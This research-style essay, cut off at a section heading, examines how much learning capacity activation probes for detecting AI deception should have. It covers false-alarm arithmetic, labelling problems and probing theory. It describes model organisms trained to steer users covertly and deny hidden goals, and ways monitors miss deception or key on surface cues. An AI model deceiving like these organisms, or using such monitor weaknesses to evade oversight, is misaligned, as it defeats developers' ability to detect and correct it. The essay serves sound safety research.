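# How much learning capacity a monitor for AI deception or misalignment should have

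## What an activation monitor is and what its capacity consists of

An activation monitor is a classifier that scores an AI model's internal state for signs that the model is deceiving someone or otherwise misbehaving. A developer trains it on labelled examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, and has to decide beforehand how powerful it should be. The options range from a weighted sum with a few thousand adjustable numbers to a second language model with billions. A larger monitor can find signals that a smaller one misses. But it can also compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model's internal state, or fit coincidental patterns in the training examples, and beyond a certain size nobody can inspect how it arrives at a score.

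The debate over classifier size predates deception monitoring. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed research on how language models represent grammar, in which some researchers wanted only linear classifiers and others argued for the most complex classifier available. Those researchers wanted to learn what a model represents. A developer who wants an alarm has somewhat different needs, and part of the difficulty in choosing a monitor's capacity is working out which of the earlier arguments still apply.

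### Activations, probes and thresholds

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are the model's activations. Their length, $d$, is 2,048 in the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-2B, 5,120 in Qwen3.5-27B, and 8,192 in Nemotron-3 Ultra.

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. In Belinkov's notation, the model is $f$, its activation at layer $l$ for an input $x$ is $f_l(x)$, and the probe is a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to some property $z$. In linguistics research, $z$ was a property such as part of speech. For a deception monitor, $z$ is whether a response is deceptive, and $g$ returns a score. The developer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every case that scores above it.

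Recall is the share of deceptive cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC, the most common summary, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random deceptive case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUROC can look respectable while the monitor is useless at any threshold a developer could afford. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained a model organism, meaning a model with a known fault put there on purpose, to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the same model denied the goal to free-tier users, their probe ranked the denials with an AUROC of 75%. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers it caught 2% of the denials,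 which is what flagging at random would achieve. (They suspect that the free-tier persona does not "believe" it has the goal, in which case the probe was right to stay quiet.)

It is also easy to set the threshold incorrectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a well-known linear probe had a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-ran the probe in *Did you lie?*, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced recall to 73.2%.

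White-box monitors read a model's activations, while black-box monitors read only text. Some black-box monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and others read only the model's actions. Since a model computes its activations from the text it reads, a probe can score well by picking up what any reader of the transcript would notice. A text-only baseline controls for this. It is a classifier that gets the same transcript but no activations, so the difference between its score and the probe's shows what the activations add.

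The size of that gap depends on the metric. SHADE-Arena is a set of test environments in which an agent does an assigned job and sometimes pursues a hidden side task as well. In these environments, the best probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues barely beat the strongest text monitor without access to the reasoning, with an AUROC of 98.7% against 97.7%. But at a 1% false-positive rate, on the largest Qwen model they tested, one of their probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a text monitor did, both in SHADE-Arena and in a second set of environments. In other cases text cannot help at all. Two of their model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, in transcripts with the same structure. A probe told the denials apart with an AUROC of 99.5%.

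### Rare deception and the cost of false alarms

Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scores a million steps taken by AI agents, of which 100 are deceptive. It flags 90 of the deceptive steps. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 steps, which makes 9,999 false alarms, so a reviewer would find deception in fewer than one in a hundred alerts.

The share of alarms that are true is the monitor's precision. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it in terms of the prevalence $\pi$, the true share of bad cases:

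$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless steps, for half the alarms in the example to be true.

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that read records of tool calls, not activations, but the same arithmetic applies to both. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, had a precision of 0.076 when 2% of sessions were attacked, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Changing only the mix of harmless sessions moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117. This is a mild case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it is used on. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, found the same problem when detecting covert agendas in model outputs, such as undisclosed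 advertising. Unless false-positive rates were extremely low, their detectors either gave auditors too many false alerts to handle or missed the rare cases. Using more capable language models as judges did not solve this problem.

Deployed systems operate at very low false-positive rates. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from its own deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. A 1% false-positive rate on twenty million sessions would have produced about 200,000 false alerts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack when choosing thresholds for detecting cyberattack requests. Extra capacity in a monitor is therefore worth adding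 mainly if it improves recall at very low false-positive rates. A better AUROC may not reflect such an improvement, because it can come from reordering cases that would never be flagged.

### What the labels mark

People who discuss deception detectors often conflate several targets. A false statement may be an honest mistake, while a knowing falsehood is one the model believes is false. Deceptive intent requires more than a knowing falsehood. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Misalignment, the pursuit of goals the developers did not intend, need not involve any falsehood. Cooney and colleagues think one could probably train a model with misaligned goals that it isn't aware enough of to report, even if it were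 honest.

These targets overlap only partly. A true statement can be meant to mislead, and an actor can speak a false line without intending to deceive anyone. A model with a mistaken belief can even say something true that it believes is false.

In practice, developers mostly train detectors on statements they believe the model knows are false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, whose training material includes plain factual statements, the same statements under opposite instructions about honesty, and answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?". *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) adds omissions and exaggerations to outright fabrications. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts and state that they do not target intent. They count a model as believing something if the context clearly states it, if the model says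 it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Their training data use the first criterion, because it lets them label each example from the transcript alone and use the same data for any model.

Researchers settle on falsehood because nobody has a good set of examples labelled for deceptive intent. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. An opossum that plays dead deceives by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the other player will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice looks more like the opossum. Role-play also makes intent harder to label. Given a scenario in which it guards a secret facility and must reassure the President, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture, as if writing fiction. When a system prompt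 told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, the researchers found it so hard to talk out of this that they think its belief about itself had changed, so "I am Qwen" would be sincere.

Using falsehood as the target has the same problems, because it also depends on what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs that would make their statements lies.

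Training pushes a monitor to match its labels. If most of the "deceptive" examples are role-play or obedience to an instruction to lie, then role-play and obedience predict the labels very well. A feature that accompanies deception in the training data but isn't itself deception is a surface correlate. Style, topic and proper names are common ones. More capacity lets a monitor match the labels more closely, whether they mark deception or a surface correlate.

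### The form of the function

The capacity of a monitor is the range of functions it can learn. The most familiar part of it is the form of the function. Write $h$ for a single activation vector of length $d$. The simplest probe in use takes the average activation of the deceptive examples, subtracts the average of the honest ones, and scores a new case by how far it lies in that direction:

$$s(h) = (\mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}})^\top h$$

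Two averages determine everything, and no optimisation takes place. Logistic regression has the same shape, a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, but training is free to choose the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best predict the labels:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Both are linear probes. A weighted sum cannot express certain simple relations, and lying offers a neat example. Imagine that one entry of $h$ is $+1$ if the model believes a claim and $-1$ if it disbelieves it, while another is $+1$ if the model asserts the claim and $-1$ if it denies it. The model lies when the two disagree. No weighted sum of the two entries separates lies from honest statements, but their product does so at once, being $-1$ for every lie and $+1$ otherwise. If the model has already computed the mismatch and stored it along some direction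 of its own, a linear probe is enough. Quadratic terms supply the missing products:

$$s(h) = b + w^\top h + \sum_{i \le j} W_{ij}\, h_i h_j$$

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear probe to a polynomial, training the higher-degree terms one degree at a time and keeping the earlier ones fixed. With $d = 5{,}120$, there are about 13 million distinct quadratic terms and about 22 billion cubic ones. To avoid learning a separate coefficient for each, the paper writes the quadratic part as $\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r (u_r^\top h)^2$, a weighted sum of the squared projections of $h$ onto $R$ learned directions, which needs only $R(d+1)$ parameters.

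A small neural network bends the boundary in another way. With one hidden layer,

$$s(h) = w_2^\top\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $W_1$ has 256 rows, the network takes 256 weighted sums of the activation, cuts each off below zero and adds up what remains. All of these formulas take a single vector. An attention probe takes the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of a whole text and learns which tokens deserve weight:

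$$s = b + \sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t\, v^\top h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_{u=1}^{n} e^{q^\top h_u}}$$

The vector $q$ determines each token's weight, and $v$ determines the score that this weight multiplies. Developers usually combine several such heads, often after passing the activations through a small network, and have built variants for very long inputs.

Small transformers have still more capacity. They use the same architecture as language models and can relate tokens and layers to one another. The monitors with the most capacity are whole language models, such as activation oracles, which give written answers to questions about another model's activations.

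Here are the counts of adjustable numbers for a model with $d = 5{,}120$. The counts for the six-layer monitors come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, and the rest follow from the formulas.

| Monitor | What it reads | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | one token, one layer | 5,121 |
| One attention head | all tokens, one layer | 10,241 |
| Six logistic regressions, averaged | one token, six layers | 30,726 |
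| Network with 256 hidden units | one token, one layer | 1,311,233 |
| Covariance probe | last user and assistant turn, six layers | 3,965,313 |
| Small transformer | last user and assistant turn, six layers | 7,610,113 |
| Six 256-unit networks, averaged | one token, six layers | 7,867,398 |
| All linear and quadratic terms | one token, one layer | 13,114,881 |

The parameter counts in the table are a poor ranking of capacity. The six averaged networks have more parameters than the transformer, but none of them can compare one token with another, and Hollinsworth and colleagues reasonably call the transformer their high-capacity probe. The full quadratic has ten times as many parameters as the single 256-unit network, but the network can draw boundaries that no quadratic can.

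### Input span and search

Hollinsworth and colleagues use "capacity" only for parameters and treat input span, the number of tokens and layers a monitor reads at once, as a separate variable. The two vary independently, but a wider span also enlarges the set of functions a monitor can learn, so a comparison of monitor sizes has to account for both.

One token at one layer gives 5,120 numbers, and a thousand tokens at six layers give about 31 million. A monitor can process these without extra parameters by averaging over the tokens and applying the same weighted sum, but a signal confined to one token in a thousand then shrinks by a factor of a thousand. The covariance probe in the table keeps more information by recording how the activations vary together across the text. It ignores the order of the tokens, though, so it may miss a lie that depends on that order.

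A developer can also widen the span a probe draws on by appending a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filling in the answer, and reading the activation at the end. By then the monitored model has processed the whole transcript in light of the question, so the probe needs only the last token. The extra computation happens inside the monitored model and adds no parameters to the monitor, but how well the method works depends on that model's capability. On SHADE-Arena, changing the question's wording moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and by at most 0.06 on the versions with 9 billion parameters or more.

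The last component of capacity is the amount of search over training runs and probe designs, which is easy to overlook because it can't be seen in the finished monitor. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs and the best are kept, to try about 2,500 probe designs. Picking the best seed instead of a middling one typically lowered their weighted test error by only 0.003, while going from an averaged linear probe to the best architecture lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

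Every candidate tried is another chance to fit the noise in the validation set. If a developer fixes $k$ candidates in advance and tests each on $n$ examples, then with 95% probability none of the measured error rates is off by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 validation examples, that margin is 4.3 percentage points for a single candidate, 6.4 for 100 and 7.6 for 2,500. Searching over more candidates therefore adds capacity slowly, and a larger validation set offsets the increase. The formula understates the margin for AlphaEvolve, which writes new programs after seeing how the old ones scored. Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the early improvement in their run came from fitting noise in the validation scores.

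### Linear does not mean low capacity

With few examples and long vectors, a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels, so its simplicity does not ensure that it detects only what the activations already represent. Suppose the rows of a matrix $H$ are 1,000 training activations of 5,120 numbers each, none of them a weighted sum of the others, and a coin toss gives each row a label of $+1$ or $-1$. Because the rows are linearly independent, the equation $Hw = y$ has a solution $w$ for every list of labels $y$. A linear probe with weights $w$ puts every example on its assigned side, so linear probes can separate these 1,000 points perfectly under all $2^{1000}$ labellings.

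Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 where this freedom ends. In the form given in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), the number of labellings of $m$ points in $n$ dimensions that a linear separator without an offset can produce is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{m-1}{k}$$

When $m$ is no larger than $n$, this count equals $2^m$, the number of possible labellings. At $m = 2n$ it is exactly half of them. For $n = 5{,}120$ that means 10,240 examples, and by 15,000 the share is close to zero. Even the difference of class means, which involves no optimisation, can partly fit arbitrary labels. With 1,000 points from a symmetric Gaussian in 5,120 dimensions, half labelled each way at random, it classifies about 99% of its own training points correctly.

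A probe has less effective capacity on real activations than on random points, because real activations tend to lie near a smaller number of dimensions. Developers also usually penalise large weights during training, which reduces capacity further. The number of training examples matters more. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 152,980 transcripts, about thirty for each dimension of a 5,120-dimensional model, and at that size a linear probe can no longer fit arbitrary labels. Across their linear and small-network probes, the worst layer ended with a training loss of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for blind guessing and zero for a perfect fit.

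But with a few hundred or a few thousand examples, infinitely many weightings fit the training set perfectly, and some of them rely on surface correlates. Testing on held-out examples exposes pure memorisation, but it doesn't expose reliance on a correlate that the held-out examples share with the training set, as they will if both come from the same source. To measure how much a probe can learn on its own, researchers train a second copy on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is called selectivity. For the 1,000 points above, selectivity on the training data is zero, because the probe fits both the real and the random labels with 100% accuracy.

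## Does the monitor read the answer or compute it?

Researchers devised selectivity because of a doubt about what a probe's accuracy proves. A probe that predicts a property from a model's activations may be reading off a result that the model has already computed. It may also be computing the property itself from other things in the activations, such as which words the text contains. The oldest argument for small probes starts from this ambiguity and goes in steps:

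1. A model's activations preserve nearly everything in the text that produced them.
2. A flexible enough classifier, given enough labelled examples, can learn any function of what it reads.
3. So if the text settles the property at all, some probe will predict it from the activations, even if the model never computed it.
4. The success of a very flexible probe is therefore no evidence that the model represents the property. A probe too weak to do the computation gives better evidence when it succeeds.

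Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes the extreme case of a probe that computes the answer, using a model trained on a board game. The "probe" could be a much more powerful model that recovers the moves from the activations and then works out the position itself. A deception monitor of this kind would reconstruct the transcript and judge it as a careful reader would. It might catch many lies without using any information about what the monitored model believes.

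The second premise is true only in the limit. A network with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough, but a real probe has a fixed width and a finite training set. We can therefore try to measure how much of the computation a particular probe could do on its own.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes with a task that a probe can solve only by memorising, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their model was ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn in proportion to how often the real tags occur. Each word kept its tag in every sentence. They then measured each probe's selectivity on held-out sentences.

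ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have recognised the words and memorised a tag for each. The test depends on each word having the same tag wherever it appears. If every occurrence were labelled separately at random, like the 1,000 points in the previous section, no probe could do better than chance on new sentences.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
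|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The wide network beat the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags, but it could also memorise enough random tags to get 92.8% of them right, so its score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's 71.2% on the random tags is also substantial. Cutthe hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten, and accuracy barely fell while much of the selectivity returned. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably help.

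The choice of probe was less clear on a harder task than tagging, which was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, got 89.0% right with a selectivity of 6.6, while a network with two hidden layers got 93.9% right with a selectivity of 1.9. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that a researcher might sometimes prefer the network.

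They also found a case where a large probe seems to compute the answer rather than read it. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the large probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, an error the linear probe made much less often. They guess that the large probe detected the final "-s" and the signs of a proper name separately, then combined them to reach its own conclusion.

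Selectivity is a flawed measure of a probe's capacity because control-task accuracy also depends on the representation. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes of the same form and size on the random tags at three levels of ELMo. Accuracy was 96.3% on the word embeddings at the bottom, 91.9% one layer up and 89.4% at the top. It fell because a word's identity becomes harder to recover as ELMo mixes in context.

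Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on the second contextual layer than on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. They suggested that the probe on the first layer was relying on word identity. That explanation is sensible, but it means that selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, so a minimum selectivity that makes sense for one layer or model may not make sense for another.

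### Charging a probe for its complexity

Voita and Titov proposed to let the probe be as large as it likes and charge it for what it uses. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Alice also has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both already had a trained probe $p$, the cost would be

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

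which is the usual training loss, measured in bits. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, so Alice has to pay for that too. The total is the description length of the labels.

One way to pay is to send the weights, with a discount for weights whose exact value hardly matters. The other way, the online code, avoids sending any weights. Alice sends a small first block of labels with no compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. Call the blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, let $K$ be the number of possible labels, and let $q_j$ be the probe trained on every block before $B_j$. The cost in bits is then

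$$|B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block. If the activations already contain the answer in a simple form, the probe finds it after a few blocks and the rest cost little. If the probe has to memorise, Alice keeps paying full price for every word that has not turned up before.

On ELMo's first contextual layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones 515. On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, by 96.3% to 93.7%, yet they took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real tags. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but their description length was never shorter.

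The version that sends weights also prunes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save. A probe on the first contextual layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. So a probe's initial size is a poor guide to how much computing it ends up doing. This somewhat weakens the argument for small probes, because a large probe that learns its task from a few examples, and could do it with a few dozen units, has probably found something that was already in the representation.

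Description length still depends on a choice, because the number of bits needed to encode a weight depends on which weights one assumes to be likely beforehand. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher could always adjust this assumption to favour a particular probe. They instead train many probes on each representation, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep the probes that no other probe beats on both. They measure complexity in several ways, including the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix and how well a network can fit its training set when the labels are shuffled.

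They keep both axes, accuracy and simplicity, because either one alone gives a silly answer. If only accuracy counts, probing becomes ordinary engineering to build the best tagger. If only simplicity counts, the winner is a one-hot encoding, which gives each word its own coordinate and contains no grammar. It wins because a word's identity is usually enough to determine its tag, and a dictionary lookup tags 86% of English words correctly. When complexity meant the size of a linear probe's weights, one-hot vectors and fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, beat the language model BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

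BERT outperformed fastText once the task changed to parsing whole sentences. In English, the area under its curve was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText. Marathi was an exception, with fastText slightly ahead. Comparisons of deception monitors face a similar risk, because quite different monitors will look alike if the test set's wording or topics give away most of the labels.

### The case for the best available probe

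The opposite advice also dates from 2020. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that one should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Let $S$ be a sentence, $R$ the activations it produces and $T$ the label. The information that $R$ carries about $T$ is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$, in bits:

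$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe $q$ gives an upper bound. Its average loss on new data is

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities $p$ and is never negative. So $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ never exceeds the true information. Every probe gives an underestimate, the best probe gives the smallest error, and to restrict the probe is to choose a worse estimate on purpose. They regard Hewitt and Liang's question, whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe learned the task, as a false dichotomy.

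They also object to control tasks directly. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language requires some memorisation.

The second half of their paper uses the same argument against probing itself. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on the sentence $S$ can add information about its grammar $T$, so the activations $R$ satisfy $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover $S$ from $R$, so the reverse inequality also holds and the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would then measure how much information the sentence contains about its grammar, and it would return the same number for BERT as for an untrained network that also gives every sentence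 different activations.

Their measurements confirm that this quantity differs little between representations. English tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best of 50 networks trained on BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and the best trained on fastText vectors left 0.39, so BERT's context added only 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages the measured gain was zero or negative. Under their assumption, BERT's activations also determine which word is present, so the true gain cannot be negative, and the negative measurements come from probes that failed to extract all the information.

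Pimentel and colleagues concede that researchers who want simple probes may instead be interested in how easy the information is to extract, and they leave it to others to define that ease. The theorem about equal information is a precise version of the third step in the argument for small probes. Both sides accept that a strong enough probe can recover anything the text determines, but they disagree about whether recovering it was the goal.

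Activations can help a monitor for two reasons, even though the inequality seems to imply that they contain nothing about deception that the transcript lacks. First, the model has already done a great deal of computation on the text, and its activations hold intermediate results that a small reader of the transcript could not reproduce. Second, activations depend on the model's weights as well as on the text, and the inequality compares the two only for one fixed, known model. Someone with the transcript and the weights could recompute every activation, but a text monitor has only the transcript. Different weights can explain how a probe told apart the true and false denials of Hollinsworth and colleagues' two model organisms.

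### The Othello board

A model trained on the board game Othello shows how hard it can be to tell whether a probe reads an answer or computes it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the sequence of squares played, and it learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations.

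Li and colleagues found that linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. As a check, they trained both kinds of probe on a copy of the model with random weights. There the hidden-layer probes got about 26% of squares wrong, hardly better than the linear ones, so they were evidently not working out the board from the raw moves. Li and colleagues also edited the model's activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. They concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the position.

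*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. The model plays both sides, and it represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next. With these labels a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, whereas with black and white labels a linear probe reached 75.0% and a nonlinear one 98.7%. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), also used "mine" and "yours" labels and got 90.8% at the first layer and 99.5% at the last.

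The earlier failure occurred because a disc's colour is the product of two features. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc's colour is then $c = p \cdot m$, with $+1$ for black. A linear probe that reads $m$ gets the colour right on Black's turns and wrong on White's. The lie example in the previous section has the same structure, but there the two factors are what the model believes and what it asserts. Nanda speculates that the nonlinear probe had learned to extract the two features and combine them in this way.

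So the nonlinear probe probably did compute the colour, but only the last step. The model had done the hard part, keeping track of discs that flip when a distant move encloses them. The model also uses the direction that the new probe found. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along it to flip a disc, the average number of errors in the predicted legal moves, judged against the altered board, fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more elaborate edits had reached 0.12.

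Before this result, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, thought the representation was truly nonlinear. He later gave an analogy that calls the distinction itself into question. If a neuron in a physics model has a value equal to the square of the distance between two objects, it represents distance nonlinearly. But gravity depends on the squared distance, so one could equally say that the neuron represents the natural quantity linearly.

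The Othello case suggests two remedies for a developer whose linear deception probe fails. The developer can use a more flexible probe or train the probe on a different label, closer to the distinction the model represents internally. That label may be hard to guess. Nanda found the one for Othello only after happening to notice neurons that fired on every other move.

### Aligning any network with any algorithm

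Editing activations, as both Othello teams did, seems to offer a way to settle the dispute, because it tests what the model uses and not just what a classifier can predict. Causal abstraction turns such edits into a general method. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be following and learns an alignment map, which identifies the part of the hidden state that holds each variable of the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces the part that holds some variable with the same part from a run on another input, and checks whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

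Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the task. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
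- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the hidden state identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can compute what the algorithm would do and output a hidden state that makes the network produce that answer. The argument that activations and text hold equal information relies on the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues show that this assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.

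The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so they tested whether one can be learned. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it has to name the recipient, Juana. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learned the task. An eight-layer nonlinear map aligned an algorithm for the task with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect even for randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only once the model was fully trained, and they improved roughly in step with its performance.

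This repeats an earlier argument about probes, with alignment maps in place of classifiers. Linear maps alone may miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly, but success is meaningless if every map is allowed. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to set a limit between these extremes.

One of their further experiments makes the dilemma less severe. The learned map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The perfect scores on random networks therefore depended on having seen the names before, and a test on new names would have shown this. The maps also had limits in practice. On a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one of three proposed algorithms stayed at around 50% with every map, apparently because the nonlinear map was too small.

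A restriction to linear maps loses more if models often encode concepts nonlinearly, and researchers interpret the evidence on this differently. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that some concepts are nonlinear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. The restriction is also an incomplete safeguard, because *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher was looking for. In one task, such a map let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

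### Detecting without explaining

A developer can reply that little of this matters for a monitor. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know what ELMo represents, and a probe that computed the answer itself would have misled them. A monitor's purpose is to flag deception. If it computes the answer from partial information in the activations and is right on the cases it encounters in deployment, it serves that purpose, and the advice to use the best available probe is sound.

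The reply holds to the extent that the developer can test the monitor on cases like those it will meet. Sutter and colleagues' map looked perfect at first but failed when the names changed. A monitor that has memorised which ingredients accompanied deception in its training data can fail in the same way, and developers seldom have labelled examples of the deception they most want to catch.

It also matters where the monitor gets its information. A quadratic probe that multiplies the model's belief by its assertion is computing the answer, but it takes the belief from the model, so it can catch a lie about something the developer knows nothing about. A large monitor that recovers the text and judges whether a claim is true needs its own information about the subject. It may well have enough to check a claim about the capital of Australia, but it may not have enough to check a coding agent's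 claim that a patch to an unfamiliar program is safe, even if the agent has the information to tell that the claim is false. This second kind of monitor gets worse as the monitored model becomes more capable than it, and ordinary test questions, whose answers the developer knows, will not reveal the difference between the two kinds. A text-only baseline gives some warning, since a monitor that never beats a text reader of similar ability may also be judging claims from the text.

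The distinction matters most when the monitor flags nothing. Suppose a company cites the absence of flags as evidence that its model was not knowingly deceiving anyone. That absence is some evidence for the claim if the monitor reads the model's beliefs, but if the monitor computes its own answer from the transcript, it shows only that the transcript looked honest.

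## Surface correlates: scoring well without detecting deception

Selectivity reveals whether a probe has memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on a surface correlate. If the deceptive training examples are more formal than the honest ones, a probe that detects formality will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. But it will fail when the monitored model deceives someone in casual prose.

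Making a probe small does little to stop it from relying on surface correlates of deception, as the worked example below shows. People often argue otherwise, on the grounds that a probe that can learn fewer functions can pick up fewer accidental features.

### A cue that outweighs the signal

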